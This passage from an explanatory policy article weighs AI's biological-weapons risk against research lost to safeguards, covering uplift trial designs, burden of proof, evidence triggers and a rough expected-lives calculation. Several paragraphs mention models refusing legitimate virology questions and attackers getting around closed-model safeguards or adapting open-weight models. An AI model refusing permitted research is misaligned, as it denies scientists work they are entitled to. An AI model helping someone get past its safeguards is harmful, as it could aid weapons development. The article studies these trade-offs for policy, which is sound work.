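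According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the Active Site baseline was unrealistic because a real attacker could post questions on forums or email experts, perhaps with an innocent cover story. Its proposed alternative is to give both groups every realistic tool, but give only one group a language model. This design might well reduce the measured uplift, because people without a model could get some of the same help from other people.

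The post also suggests, with less confidence, that attackers are more likely to adapt an open-weight model than to get past the safeguards on a closed one. If so, trials should use adapted open-weight models. The experimenters would then have to decide what data an attacker would train the model on, and that choice could determine the result.

Much of this disagreement comes from people asking different questions. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model would add to the tools people already have, including competitors' models. A government preparing for pandemics needs to know how much AI as a whole has increased the risk.

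A trial could answer both questions by comparing four groups: one with only search engines, one that could also ask other people, one with a year-old open-weight model, and one with the newest closed model. If the older open-weight model provided most of the benefit, tighter limits on the newest model would achieve little against the same attackers.

### Who has to prove what?

Peppin and colleagues, citing Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, want policymakers to support better experiments rather than require tests that may not measure real risk. AI Frontiers argues instead that "work on safety measures should not wait until the threat is proven," because safeguards can take months to build and hundreds of millions of people can use the model in the meantime. Sella Nevo of RAND similarly says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows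 how quickly AI's biological abilities will advance or who will exploit them first, but that there is time now to build defences.

Neither side can meet a strict burden of proof. Researchers can't ethically test a whole attack, so a rule requiring proof of danger might be met only after people had died. Developers also can't prove that no user will ever cause harm, so requiring proof of safety would block every capable model. Anthropic's compromise is to add safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but it can still revise the threshold, as it did with CB-2.

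Panjabi suggests agreeing in advance on what evidence should lead to what action. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and daughter in Cambodia and killed the daughter. He advised against alerting the president immediately, because his team had already decided to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and hospital data showed nothing unusual. For AI and biology he proposes three triggers:

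| What he is watching for | What he wants in response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or uses one in an automated laboratory | Tools that mark and trace AI-generated designs |
| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

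This would make it harder for either side to change its standard of evidence after seeing a result. But some of the responses have to be in place before anyone could notice the trigger. Without tracing tools, for example, a supplier may not know that AI designed a sequence. The word "substantially" in the third trigger is as vague as "meaningful" and "significant" in the companies' thresholds. The third trigger could settle an argument if it specified a number, such as a 25% completion rate among novices in a repeat of the Active Site trial.

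### How should lost research count against a rare catastrophe?

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends considering how much help new information would give to both well-meaning and malicious people. The same comparison makes sense for a language model's answers, since the possibility that an answer could help an attacker is not enough reason to withhold it.

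The Forecasting Research Institute survey can be used to estimate roughly how many lives safeguards would save. The median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the smallest the survey counted, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save an expected 850 lives a year. On that basis, the safeguards would be worth having if the treatments and vaccines they delayed led to fewer than 850 deaths a year. For an epidemic that killed 2.5 million, Righetti's central estimate, that limit would be about 21,000.

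Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate questions, but not how many projects those refusals delay or how much harm the delays do. Safeguards also differ in how much they harm research. Checking customers who order DNA probably does much less harm than refusing a large share of virology questions.

People can reasonably judge risk by more than expected deaths. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 10,000 deaths a year have the same expected value, but many people would give priority to preventing the first because a catastrophe on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Others would give more weight to patients who are already ill and could benefit from faster research. This disagreement is about values, so better data can't settle it.

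Researchers also disagree about who should decide which research is too dangerous. One professor quoted by Wain-Hobson worries that companies such as Anthropic can judge a line of research too dangerous and shut it down. Wain-Hobson replies that academics have a poor record of policing themselves. Public oversight would avoid leaving the decision to either group, but it would have to work quickly enough to handle everyday questions.

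Some institutions are trying to reduce the conflict between the two aims. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up drug development and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Steph Guerra, who worked on biosecurity at the White House and on AI testing at a US government agency before joining RAND, argues in *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) for several layers of protection that leave room for legitimate research. If controls on DNA orders and laboratories work well, a developer can let its model answer more questions, because the model's refusals are no longer the main safeguard against an attacker building a weapon.
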